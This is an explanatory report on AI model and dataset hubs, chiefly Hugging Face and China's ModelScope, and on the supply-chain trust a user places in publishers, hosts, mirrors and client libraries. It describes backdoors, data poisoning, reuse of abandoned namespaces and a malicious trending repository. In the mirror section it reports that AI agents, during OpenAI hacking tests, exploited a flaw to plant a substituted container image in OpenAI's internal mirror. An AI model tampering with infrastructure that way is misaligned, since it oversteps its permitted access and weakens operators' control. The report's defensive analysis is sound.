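# National AI model and dataset platforms and the question of supply-chain trust

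## How models and datasets are shared, and whom a user trusts

An AI model hub is a website where people upload, find and download trained AI models and the datasets used to train them. Most public sharing happens on Hugging Face, a hub run by a U.S.-based company of the same name. In *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025), the company counted more than 2 million public models and half a million public datasets on the hub. China and other countries have their own hubs, and states own, fund or sponsor some of them. The Chinese hub ModelScope belongs to the technology company Alibaba.

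Anyone who downloads a model from a hub relies on strangers. The publisher, the person or organisation that made and uploaded the model, could have built something harmful into it. The host, the organisation that runs the hub and distributes its files, could send something other than what the publisher uploaded. Security specialists use the term "supply chain" for everyone and everything between the making of a product and its use, and the question of trust is how much of that chain a user can check. The publisher and host are often in different countries, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the other, but public argument about "Chinese AI" often treats them as one party.

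### Model files, datasets and client libraries

A downloaded model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the model learned in training and which determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. On a hub, the weights sit in a repository, which Hugging Face describes as a version-controlled folder, meaning that it keeps the current files and a history of changes to them. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the guide to its download tool, lists 26 files in the repository for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They include small settings files, files for converting text into numbers and back, and several copies of the same weights in formats for different software, most of them around 500 to 700 megabytes. A person can read the settings files but cannot tell what the model will do by reading the weights.

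A dataset is a collection of examples for training or testing a model. Andrew Lohn's *Poison in the Well* (2021) describes how developers start from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, because building such a set themselves costs too much. By then, ImageNet had grown to over 14 million images, which people had sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories.

A client library is the code on a user's computer that fetches files from the hub and loads them. Hugging Face's client library is called huggingface_hub. In October 2025, Hugging Face reported that the library was downloaded 113.5 million times a month and that over 200,000 code repositories depended on it, including widely used tools such as Keras and LangChain. Many people therefore run it without having chosen it, because another program they use depends on it.

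### One download, step by step

A user who wants GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, needs only to write "zai-org/GLM-5.2", which is the publisher's account name and the model name separated by a slash. *huggingface-hub 1.25.1*, Hugging Face's introduction to its client library, uses this model as its first example.

The client library turns that name into a web address. The user trusts the library to contact the right host, and trusts the host to have given the account "zai-org" to the real Z.ai. The name doesn't specify a host, so two people can type the same instruction and deal with different companies under different laws. By default the library contacts Hugging Face, but a setting can change that. Red Hat's *Environment variables*, a manual for software that runs models on servers, lists a switch that makes the program load models from ModelScope instead. Xinference, another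 such program, selects ModelScope automatically when it detects that the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, according to its *Download Sources*. Xinference also advises people who have trouble reaching Hugging Face to point the software at a mirror, which is a copy of one hub's files served by another host.

Unless the user specifies a version, the tool downloads the latest one from the repository's main branch, according to Hugging Face, so the same command can fetch different files at different times. The user therefore trusts the publisher not to have added anything harmful since the user last checked, and the host to report truthfully which version is the latest. A more careful user can request a fixed version by its 40-character identifier.

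When a user downloads a large file, it may not come from Hugging Face's own address. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, a link can lead to Cloudfront, a content delivery network (a commercial system of servers that hold copies of files close to users). At this point the user has to trust the network, meaning here the delivery company and every internet provider along the route. An encrypted connection stops an outsider on the route from swapping the file, but it does not protect against the host or a delivery company that sends files on the host's behalf.

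The client library stores downloaded files in a cache, a folder on the user's disk, so that it does not have to download them again. If the publisher has changed a file and the user asks for the latest version, the library downloads the new one and keeps the old one beside it, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes. Each cached file's name is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file. Identical copies always have the same hash, and with a sound method even a one-letter change gives a different one, so two people can compare hashes instead of whole files.

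A fingerprint is useful only if its source can be trusted. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the technical description of this folder, the names come from labels that the hub attaches to its files. A separate command, which Hugging Face's *huggingface/huggingface_hub v1.1.0* introduced, recalculates the fingerprints on the user's disk and compares them with the hub's list. This detects a broken download or tampering after the file left the hub, but not tampering by a host that had changed both the file and the list.

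A digital signature can close that gap. The publisher signs the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A host without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered copy, as long as the user got the public key from another source. A valid signature is not evidence that the file is safe, since a dishonest publisher can sign too.

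Loading a model turns its files into a working program, and the user depends on the client library to read them safely. Some repositories also contain the publisher's own code, which must run on the user's machine for the model to work. In *ModelScope从modelhub直接下载的模型需要通过vllm部署的时候需要在什么地方设置?*, a question on Alibaba's developer site about running a model from ModelScope, the forum user 防火防爆 (2024) had received a warning to read such code before turning on a setting named "trust_remote_code", and asked where to find the setting. The answer gave a sample command with the setting already on and did not mention reading the code.

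Running the model takes a few more lines of code, as the instructions in OpenAI's *gpt oss 20b* show. By this point the host and network have delivered the weights, and the user relies on those weights and so on their publisher. The publisher might have planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. But if the host altered the weights in transit, the result would look the same, and the user could not tell from the model's behaviour which of the two was to blame.

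Datasets follow the same route up to the cache, and then a developer trains a model on them. In data poisoning, an attacker changes training data to teach a model what the attacker wants. The effects therefore appear later, in a product released under someone else's name.

### Foreign-hosted and foreign-origin

A file is foreign-hosted if the user downloads it from a host under another country's law, and foreign-origin if its publisher is under another country's law. Both terms are relative to the user's country. For a user in the United States, none of the four possible combinations is unusual.

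| | From Hugging Face (U.S. host) | From ModelScope (Chinese host) |
|---|---|---|
| **U.S. publisher** | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b: neither | A copy of gpt-oss-20b: foreign-hosted only |
| **Chinese publisher** | Z.ai's GLM-5.2: foreign-origin only | Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct: both |

SGLang's *Use Models From ModelScope* uses the Qwen model as its example, and a single setting again switches the host. The American model on the Chinese host appears in EvalScope's *GPT-OSS Model Evaluation*, a guide to testing OpenAI's open-weight models, which recommends downloading from ModelScope, where the account is named "openai-mirror". For a user in Shanghai, the labels in the table are reversed, and for a user in Nairobi, every combination is both foreign-hosted and foreign-origin.

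If a U.S. agency banned Chinese models, its staff could still download gpt-oss-20b from ModelScope, and if it banned Chinese hosts instead, they could still download GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face. A model can also pass through more hosts than the table allows for. OneThingAI's *Update chat_template.jinja (#94)* is a page from another copy of gpt-oss-20b, which OneThingAI's server synchronised from the ModelScope mirror in May 2026. Anyone who downloads that copy relies on OpenAI as publisher and on at least two successive hosts.

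### Lohn's warning about distribution

The idea that the host deserves as much suspicion as the file goes back at least to *Poison in the Well*, a June 2021 paper by Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn first described how much machine learning relies on shared resources. Google's engineers had been able to cut the code of their translation product from 500,000 lines to 500 because the new code drew on shared datasets, trained models and a library with 2.5 million lines of its own. Developers took these resources on trust. Lohn found that the libraries that fetched models and data generally did not compare hashes, and that those that did often used MD5, which researchers had broken some 15 years earlier. An attacker can prepare a good file and a malicious one with the same MD5 hash, then swap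 them.

Lohn also argued that repairing every flaw in the data, models and libraries would not help much if the networks that distribute them were untrustworthy. The U.S. Treasury had forced GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where most programmers share code, to restrict access in sanctioned countries, and China had since begun to build competitors such as Gitee. If machine learning developers started downloading from these competitors, the sites would be another means "through which even legitimate resources could be subverted." In this scenario, the publisher of a subverted resource has done nothing wrong and may be American. His proposed remedies included a government-backed store of known-good resources and an effort to keep rival nations on the shared platforms.

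For evidence he turned to ordinary software, where the record is long:

- Intruders got inside Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and changed its code. One of their changes, a hidden password, went unnoticed for two years because it resembled the notes programmers leave for debugging. Lohn reports that analysts attributed the attack to China.
- In 2018 an attacker stole the password of the author of SSH Decorator, a tool for securing connections, and made the tool send out the secret keys it was supposed to protect.
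- The tired author of Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, handed it to a volunteer, who promptly altered it to steal Bitcoin.
- Attackers uploaded malicious packages under names close to popular ones at least 40 times between 2017 and 2020 on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python code. A student who tried the trick in 2016 reached 23 U.S. government accounts and two military ones.

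He added SolarWinds and NotPetya, two Russian operations that spread through software suppliers. These cases show that capable attackers, including governments, like to strike upstream of their victims. They are weaker support for the claim about hosts, because in each the attacker either worked at the publisher's end or exploited a confusing name, and in none did the operator of a sharing site alter files for its own users. Lohn cited no case involving a model hub from any country. His examples of poisoned models and datasets were research demonstrations, such as a review classifier that gave an attacker's chosen answer whenever the letters "cf" or "bb" appeared. He gave no example of Gitee tampering with anything, and he granted that it was "difficult to know exactly how serious the security risks are".

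The argument about hosts is an inference from their position, since a host can change the files it sends and users seldom check them. The inference is sound and applies to any host. Lohn, writing for American policymakers, held that U.S. dominance of distribution improves the odds that resources are trustworthy. That view is reasonable from an American perspective but would seem odd to Chinese policymakers. His GitHub example shows the U.S. government acting through a host, though it did so by cutting off access, not by changing files.

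Some of the facts have changed since 2021, when Lohn listed GitHub, a site called ModelZoo and developers' personal pages as places to find trained models. He mentioned Hugging Face mainly as one link in a hypothetical supply chain. His warning about Chinese code-sharing sites applied only if they became popular with machine learning developers. ModelScope is a hub for models, and programs that developers use well beyond China now include a built-in option to download from it.

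## The national platforms and who stands behind them

China's hubs are much smaller than Hugging Face, and the state's involvement in them varies. A government-backed platform is one that a state owns, funds, commissions or formally sponsors. Some Chinese platforms clearly fit that description, but the largest, ModelScope, is harder to classify.

### ModelScope

ModelScope's *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) dates the hub to November 2022 and names its founders as Alibaba and the open-source committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society. CCPIT Nanjing's *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026) credits only Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy.

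ModelScope calls itself open, neutral and non-profit. Its claim of neutrality deserves some caution, because Alibaba both hosts the platform and publishes its own Qwen models there. This seemed to put rivals off in 2023, when L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, observed in *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that Chinese companies were reluctant to upload models to a competitor's hub. Baidu's AI Studio had the same difficulty, and Baidu also made contributors use its own programming framework. The reluctance has since faded. *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese edition of ModelScope's report, counts more than 1,000 contributing organisations, including Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and several leading universities.

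Local governments support ModelScope. In November 2025, the hub opened a developer centre in a Hangzhou science park, with shared laboratories and help for new companies. More than 60 developers moved in within weeks. City officials plan to offer data services, application testing and training through ModelScope, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice*. Nanjing hosted the hub's developer conference in 2026 and announced closer cooperation with Alibaba there. Neither city claims to own ModelScope or to have commissioned it. It is best described as a company's hub, co-founded by a professional society and supported by cities.

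Almost every figure for ModelScope's size comes from ModelScope itself or its supporters. The city of Hangzhou reported more than 140,000 models and 20 million users in January 2026, and ModelScope reported more than 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and 25 million users in April. The model counts are compatible if the hub grew quickly or the city used an older number. The newsletter China Policy also reported about 170,000 models in a 2026 analysis, but it may have been repeating ModelScope's count.

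Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets by September 2026, according to NVIDIA, the U.S. chipmaker that had just agreed to buy it. That is roughly 17 times as many of each as ModelScope reported in April. The ratio for models was far higher in 2023, when ModelScope had just over 1,000 at the end of July and Hugging Face had more than 365,000 in October.

The number of models on a hub is a poor guide to how much it offers, since many are variants of others. By mid-2025, more than 113,000 models on Hugging Face were based on the Qwen family, according to *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (Hugging Face, 2026). That is equal to two-thirds of the number of models in ModelScope's catalogue.

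ModelScope claims 25 million users, while NVIDIA puts Hugging Face's total at 18 million, although Hugging Face offers far more to download. These figures don't establish that ModelScope has the larger active community, because neither company defines a user and one may count accounts that the other leaves out. ModelScope has also given away more than 100 million hours of GPU time, which could attract many people who never publish a model.

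### Gitee, OpenAtom and the state laboratories

The state's role is more explicit in Gitee, a code-sharing site run by the company OSChina. Borak reported in *China pins its hopes on Gitee as an open source alternative* that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology chose Gitee in July 2020 to build an independent Chinese platform for open-source code, with the help of ten organisations including Huawei. In this report's terms, the ministry commissioned the platform and a private company owns it.

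Gitee had about 14 million users in 2026, compared with 150 million for GitHub, according to China Policy. It was not an important source of AI models when L-Squared looked in October 2023. A search for "Llama", Meta's widely used open-weight model, returned about 200 results on Gitee and more than 9,000 on Hugging Face.

A month before the ministry chose Gitee, it backed the creation of the OpenAtom Foundation, a non-profit whose founders include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. OpenAtom looks after open-source software projects and helps write the standards that determine how government bodies buy them. Xie Shaofeng, its chair since March 2026, spent two decades at the ministry. China Policy argues that companies and government offices hesitate to depend on software that one firm controls, and that a foundation eases this worry by presenting the software as shared property. OpenAtom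 and the cloud business of Alibaba, which owns the largest Chinese hub, are both helping to draft a voluntary national standard for open-source model platforms.

State laboratories are a third kind of backer. The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. The laboratory is the main institution behind OpenI, a smaller hub, and also provides computing power to companies that train large models. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenDataLab, a platform for datasets, and OpenCompass, a system for testing models. It also publishes its own models on ModelScope. In 2023 the government selected six companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, to develop national standards for language models under the laboratory's leadership.

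India's government runs AIKosh, the European Union has funded the AI-on-Demand platform, and a South Korean public agency runs AI Hub.

The table sets the two main Chinese platforms beside Hugging Face. The operators or their partners supplied the figures for Hugging Face and ModelScope.

| | Hugging Face | ModelScope | Gitee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | A private U.S. company, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | Alibaba | OSChina, a private Chinese company |
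| **State role** | No state ownership or commission; regulators must clear the sale | A professional society as co-founder; support from Hangzhou and Nanjing | The industry ministry commissioned it in 2020 to build a national code platform |
| **Main contents** | Models, datasets and applications | Models and datasets | Program code |
| **Models** | More than 3 million | More than 170,000 | Few in 2023 |
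| **Users** | More than 18 million | More than 25 million | About 14 million |

The Chinese state influences platforms through regulation as well as ownership and sponsorship, and its rules also apply to private hosts with no government backing. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs recurring enforcement campaigns that now extend to open-source communities. According to China Policy, it can penalise a host that fails to check users' identities or to remove problematic models and datasets promptly.

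### The fear of losing GitHub

China's interest in having its own platforms grew out of its dependence on American ones. In 2019 GitHub restricted access in sanctioned countries. China was not one of them, but the United States was cutting Huawei off from American technology at about the same time, and Chinese developers began to worry that they would lose GitHub next. By the summer of 2020 the ministry had backed OpenAtom and chosen Gitee.

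Chinese officials and commentators based their case for national platforms on who controls the software that others rely on. In 2019 Zhao Guangli, a science reporter, warned in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that Meta and Google had built the two dominant tools for programming AI systems, PyTorch and TensorFlow, which gave them the power to set the rules. China Policy also lists GitHub as a dependency. Because GitHub is under U.S. jurisdiction, new sanctions could cut Chinese programmers off from updates overnight.

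The feared cut-off has not happened. MERICS, a German research institute on China, noted the longstanding concern that U.S. export controls would extend to open-source software, but judged this unlikely. The concern had some basis, because Congress was pressing to keep Chinese organisations out of projects on RISC-V, an open design for computer chips.

China Policy describes the domestic hubs as a safety net. It says Beijing replaces foreign software where it can, builds a parallel version where it can't, and still encourages Chinese developers to use and contribute to the global platforms. Using those platforms gives developers free resources, and their contributions earn China influence. This would explain why ModelScope and Gitee can serve their purpose while being much smaller than their American counterparts, since they have to replace the global platforms only if Chinese developers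 lose access to them.

### China's block on Hugging Face

In 2023 Chinese developers lost access to Hugging Face because their own government blocked it. Users reported trouble reaching the site in May. It soon came back, but from at least September 12 it was again unavailable to anyone without a virtual private network, a tool that routes traffic around such blocks. In October Hugging Face acknowledged the problem and attributed it to government regulations (Matsakis, 2023, *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*).

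The authorities gave no public reason. Both Matsakis and L-Squared pointed to the rules on generative AI that had taken effect in August. Those rules require providers of certain public services to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, and Hugging Face let anyone try models that had not been assessed or registered. L-Squared suggested that the authorities may also have wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms. The rules did encourage the creation of Chinese platforms for training data, but L-Squared had no direct evidence of this motive.

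After the block, researchers at businesses and universities could still reach the site because these institutions tend to have legal access to virtual private networks. Individual programmers and beginners often could not, and some who could were wary because the authorities had recently confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who used such a network. One engineer in Beijing called a series of government departments to try to have the site restored, but each referred him to another. He posted almost daily updates on his attempts and wrote that training models had become almost impossible. Others complained on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, that China had no adequate substitute. ModelScope had only about a thousand models at the time.

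Draft security requirements would also have barred companies that sold AI services to the public from training on information that China blocks, which by then included datasets on Hugging Face. The companies would also have been unable to use unregistered base models, which included nearly every model on the site.

The Chinese authorities have blocked GitHub several times, and the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee publicly criticized a block in 2013. The site's importance to programmers has so far prevented a permanent ban, a protection Hugging Face did not have in 2023.

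Chinese hubs guard against American sanctions, but they also serve people whose own government has blocked the American hub, making it hard to reach. Both reasons create demand for a domestic host, so ModelScope's growth since 2023 can't show which mattered more.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face's position also rested on its independence. In 2023 L-Squared contrasted it with the Chinese hubs because no single technology giant controlled it, although Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Intel had all invested. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that regulators had yet to clear the deal and that Nvidia aimed to close it in the first half of 2027.

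Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain open to models from every developer and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. The main commercial worry is that the new owner could favour its own products in less visible ways, such as by ranking them higher in search results or giving them better technical support. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raised the separate concern that Nvidia will be able to see which models are becoming more popular and which datasets its customers download. A promise of openness doesn't address that, because whoever runs the site has access to this information.

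The U.S. Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry concerns competition and may not lead to any action.

The deal would also make Hugging Face more like ModelScope, where the owner, Alibaba, is already one of the leading publishers. Nvidia describes itself as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. Once the sale closes, users comparing the two hubs will have to ask both owners how they treat competitors' files.

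Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the future owner of Hugging Face, left his post in November after a personal scandal, and the board announced his reinstatement on November 23. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who say that President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened personally in that decision, partly because they regarded Huang as the protector of American open-weight models. This is informal influence over a company, and nothing in the account connects it to the files on Hugging Face. Still, it makes "private" an incomplete description of the American side, just as "state-run" would be of ModelScope.

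Some users have reacted by making their own copies. In November a technology blogger urged people to download the models they cared about before Hugging Face shut down, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied, "We're not going anywhere!" There was little evidence for the blogger's prediction. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* also describes a more ordinary risk, the removal of individual models. Hugging Face had removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, and there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved. Anyone whose software downloaded that version each time it started would have had to find another copy, whoever owned the hub.

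### Chinese models on an American host

Chinese developers continued to publish on Hugging Face despite the block, and in 2025 their models had a larger share of downloads there than any other country's. Chinese models accounted for 2.7 billion downloads (44.2 percent) and American models for 1.7 billion (27.9 percent), according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a preprint analysing Hugging Face data, as reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The American share had been above 60 percent at the end of 2022.

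These percentages cover popular models in their first year, so they reflect the use of new models better than that of older ones that many programs still use. Some publishers also can't be matched to a country. Individual users account for 13.9 percent of the downloads, and international or online groups for another 7.2 percent. More than 22 percent of downloads were of models published by intermediaries such as LM Studio and mlx-community, which compress or convert models that other developers have trained. A person who downloads a compressed Qwen model from one of them relies on Alibaba to train it, the intermediary to compress it and Hugging Face to deliver it.

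China's Qwen family has since extended its lead. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an August article from China's trade promotion council. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because an automated system may download the same model many times. Even so, a nearly fivefold lead over Google is too large to dismiss as an effect of repeat downloads, and the number of models others have built on Qwen is further evidence of its lead.

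Korean developers on Hugging Face increasingly build on Chinese models. Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank, examined 1,845 models that Korean accounts published there between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3 percent were based on a Chinese model, 35.9 percent on an American one and 14.9 percent on a Korean one. The Chinese share had been 1.2 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025. Qwen alone was the base of 864 models, and Google's Gemma came second with 14.7 percent (The Korea Times, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*).

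Despite that headline, the think tank counted published models, many of which never become a service. An industry official told the newspaper that Korean developers use Chinese models largely for small experiments and everyday development work. So the survey doesn't establish that half of Korea's commercial AI runs on Chinese models, but it shows how quickly developers can switch base models when a cheaper and more adaptable one appears.

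A Korean model of this kind also complicates the label "foreign-origin". To a user in Seoul, the publisher is domestic and the host is American, while most of what the model learned may come from training in China. A rule based only on the publisher's nationality would classify such a model as Korean. The official worried mainly about dependence on Chinese models. New sanctions or a change in licence terms could disrupt a business that had built its service on one, even if it had downloaded the model from an American host.

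It is much less clear how many people outside China download from the Chinese hubs. Hangzhou's figure of 20 million ModelScope users is "worldwide" and not broken down by country. CCPIT's figures allow a rough estimate for Qwen. Its downloads across all platforms and years had passed 3 billion by August 2026, and Hugging Face's count for 2026 alone equals about two-thirds of that. If the two counts are comparable, ModelScope, every other hub and all earlier years on Hugging Face together account for only about a third of Qwen's downloads. That third includes downloads by users in China, who have the strongest reason to use ModelScope.

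Foreign users also have little need for the Chinese hubs to get the best-known models. Blankvoort (2025), in *The Chinese-Western divide in AI*, found that Chinese developers publish most of their major releases on Hugging Face. Some lesser-known models appear only on ModelScope or on WiseModel, another Chinese hub, where foreign researchers who don't read Chinese often miss them. Most users abroad are therefore likely to download Chinese models from an American host. The Chinese hubs matter most to users who want less common models or whose software selects ModelScope for them.

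## What a host can change that an uploader cannot

An uploader can change only the files in accounts it can log in to. A host stores everyone's files and answers every request for them, so whoever controls its servers can alter an honest publisher's model or send different copies to different people. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined five model hubs, including Hugging Face and ModelScope. They assume an attacker with an account on the hub, either a dishonest publisher or someone who has stolen a trusted publisher's login. They also consider an attacker who breaks into a mirror or cache to tamper with models on their way to the user, which a host could do without breaking in because it already runs the servers.

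The table lists seven things an attacker who controls a hub can do. The attacker could be the host itself, a government that gives it orders, or an intruder on its servers.

| Action | What the attacker needs | What the user sees | Would comparing copies reveal it? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replace a file for everyone** | Control of the hub's storage | A normal download, perhaps marked as an update | Yes, against any earlier copy | Everyone who downloads it afterwards |
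| **Send an altered file to chosen users** | Control of the servers that answer requests, and a way to recognise the target | A normal download | Only against a copy from outside the target group | As few as one user |
| **Let a mirror differ from its original** | Control of the mirror | A normal download | Yes, against the original | The mirror's users |
| **Change the client library** | Control of how the library's developers release it | A routine software update | Yes for the library, but not by comparing models | Everyone who installs the update |
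| **Steer search and rankings** | Control of the ranking system, or a way to game it | A popular or recommended model | No, because the file is unaltered | Everyone who relies on the ranking |
| **Reassign an abandoned name** | Control of account names, or just an account if the name is free | A familiar name that still works | Yes, against a copy of the old model | Everyone whose software still uses the name |
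| **Withhold or delete files** | Control of access to the files | An error, or an old version presented as the latest | Only by comparing lists of files and versions | Anything from one user to a whole country |

A hub needs most of these powers for ordinary work. Its staff have to remove illegal files, rank search results and fix bugs in the client library, so having the powers is not evidence that a host abuses them.

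### A swap for everyone and a swap for one user

Suppose a host replaces a popular model with an altered copy and sends it to everyone. Thousands of people may already have the original. If the host keeps the old version number, anyone who downloads that version again gets a file whose hash doesn't match their saved copy. If the host presents the altered file as a new version, the change appears in the repository's history, where the real publisher can see an update it never made. A single suspicious engineer can post the two hashes publicly so that everyone else can check their own copy.

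A swap aimed at a single organisation is much harder to notice. The host first has to recognise the target, which is often easy because many users log in to download and a company's requests tend to come from the same network addresses. The host can then send the altered file to the target and the genuine one to everybody else, and show the target a hash that matches the altered file. Two engineers at the company who compared their downloads would find no difference, since both had received the altered file. To detect the swap, they would need a copy from someone outside the company, or a hash that the publisher had announced somewhere other than the hub. Public logs of file hashes are one way to make that comparison routine.

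The attacker therefore has to choose between reach and secrecy. A broad swap could affect many users, any one of whom could expose it, while a targeted swap might affect only a ministry or a bank and never come to light. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a model hub doing either. The lack of documented cases is fairly good evidence that hosts haven't made crude swaps of popular models, because so many people could have caught them, but it is much weaker evidence that hosts haven't made targeted ones.

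Outsiders have sometimes been able to make the same swap without the host's help. Lohn pointed out in 2021 that the site offering a popular dataset of handwritten numbers did not encrypt its connections, and that ImageNet's site had only recently started doing so. Without encryption, anyone controlling part of the network route could replace the data, and users couldn't be sure which site they had reached.

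Other customers of a hosting service may also be able to tamper with models. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI systems. The attack hijacks model uploads so that one customer can run code in another's environment. The model that reaches the user can then be harmful even though the publisher uploaded a good file and the host did not intend to change it.

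### When a mirror differs from its original

Whoever runs a mirror can change its copies without touching the original hub. A user could detect a change by downloading the same file from both places and comparing them. But people often use a mirror because they can't easily reach the original, so the users who depend on it most are among the least able to check it. This was the case for developers in China after the government blocked Hugging Face.

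Companies also run private mirrors, usually to keep their computers from contacting public sites directly. OpenAI had one in its research systems, built with a product called Artifactory, that fetched software from the internet and stored copies for later use. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions with software tools) tampered with this mirror while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's August technical report describes how they did it.

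The agents targeted a container image, a ready-to-run bundle of software, from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. They exploited a previously unknown flaw that made Artifactory interpret one request in two ways. It fetched an image from an outside account the agents were using, then stored it under the trusted CyberGym image's name. Any computer at OpenAI that requested the trusted image from the mirror could then have received the agents' version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any computer did.

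The real CyberGym image hadn't changed, and neither its publisher nor its original host had made a mistake. Comparing the substituted image with the original would have revealed the switch at once, but there is no obvious reason to run that check when a computer fetches software automatically through a trusted mirror. The attack had a small reach because the mirror served only OpenAI's own research systems. A public mirror with the same kind of flaw could pass a substituted file to far more people. Siddiq and colleagues note that a tampered file can also remain in the user's local cache and run again each time the user loads the model, even without a network connection.

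### Changing the software or the search results

Hugging Face and ModelScope each provide a client library as well as a hub. An attacker who could publish an altered version of the library could make it fetch files from a different server or run the attacker's own code on the user's machine, without changing any models. Comparing model files wouldn't expose the attack, and the user couldn't trust the result anyway if the altered library checked the hashes.

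This is probably the most far-reaching item in the table, because so many programs depend on Hugging Face's library. It is also hard to keep secret, because the library's source code is public, much shorter than a model's weights, and readable by programmers. Hugging Face distributes the library through PyPI, which another organisation runs, so Hugging Face can't easily use that channel to send a special version to one company, though it could release a bad version to everyone.

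A host can change search rankings without altering any files. It can put a flawed model at the top of the results or move a better one to the tenth page, and every hash will still match the publisher's upload. Users could compare their search results with each other, but a difference might have an innocent explanation, such as language or past activity.

A high ranking can help an outsider spread malware. In May 2026, a repository that falsely presented itself as OpenAI's reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending projects, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). Its code downloaded a program designed to steal information from the user's computer. Researchers had reasonably assumed OpenAI was behind the repository, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. CipherWatch's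 figure of 244,000 affected users is uncertain. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it, and promised to review how it chooses trending projects.

Nothing in the case suggests that Hugging Face promoted the repository deliberately, but a host could give any model the same prominence without manipulating its own system. Siddiq and colleagues caution that a hub's reputation and a model's download count can lead users to ignore warnings or turn off security features, and the host also publishes those counts.

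### Taking over an abandoned name

Requesting a model by name becomes risky when the publisher leaves, because the host decides who may use the account name next. In 2025 Unit 42 reported that attackers could claim abandoned account names on Hugging Face and deliver their own models to software that still requested models under those names, a problem it called "Model Namespace Reuse".

When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the account name becomes available again, according to the security company Anvilogic, which cited Unit 42's findings. Someone else can register the name and upload a model under the same name as the old one. Any program that requests the model by name alone then receives the new file. If the replacement isn't uploaded soon after the deletion, the program's owner may see errors first and have a reason to investigate.

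Users get less warning when a model is transferred between accounts. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the model's new location, so existing programs continue to work. According to SC Media, the redirect stops if the old account is deleted and someone else registers its name and uploads a model with the same title. Requests then go to the new model, possibly without any interruption that would make the user suspicious.

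Unit 42 tested this by registering several abandoned names and showed that it could deliver a model containing a reverse shell, code that gives an outsider control of the computer that loads it. It also found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and said that the problem affected thousands of open-source projects. In one example, users could still deploy a model that a catalogue listed as verified, although its author had deleted the account. The verified label was attached to a name that someone else could take over.

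This attack requires less than any other in the table, since anyone with an account can register an available name. It is still a weakness on the host's side, because it works only if the host releases old names, which it could instead retire permanently. A dishonest host could also reassign a name that its owner was still using. After either kind of takeover, anyone who had kept a copy of the old model could compare it with the new one and find that they differed. SecurityWeek explains that the attack depends on developers fetching models by author and name. A request for the exact identifier of an earlier version would normally fail, because the impostor's repository wouldn't contain that version.

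### Withholding files

A host can also do harm by refusing to deliver files. Most refusals are obvious because the user gets an error message. GitHub's restrictions in sanctioned countries worked this way, as did Hugging Face's removal of a modified GLM-5.3. Hosts have openly and deliberately withheld files many times, whereas the other actions in the table are known mostly from outsiders' attacks and researchers' demonstrations.

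A host can also, less visibly, tell a user that an old version is the latest. If the publisher has since fixed a security fault, the user goes on running the faulty version. The files are genuine and their hashes are correct, so comparing files would not reveal the deception. The user would have to compare the list of versions with what someone else sees, or hear about the update from the publisher. As with an altered file, the host can send the outdated version to a single organisation while everyone else gets the current one.

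### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

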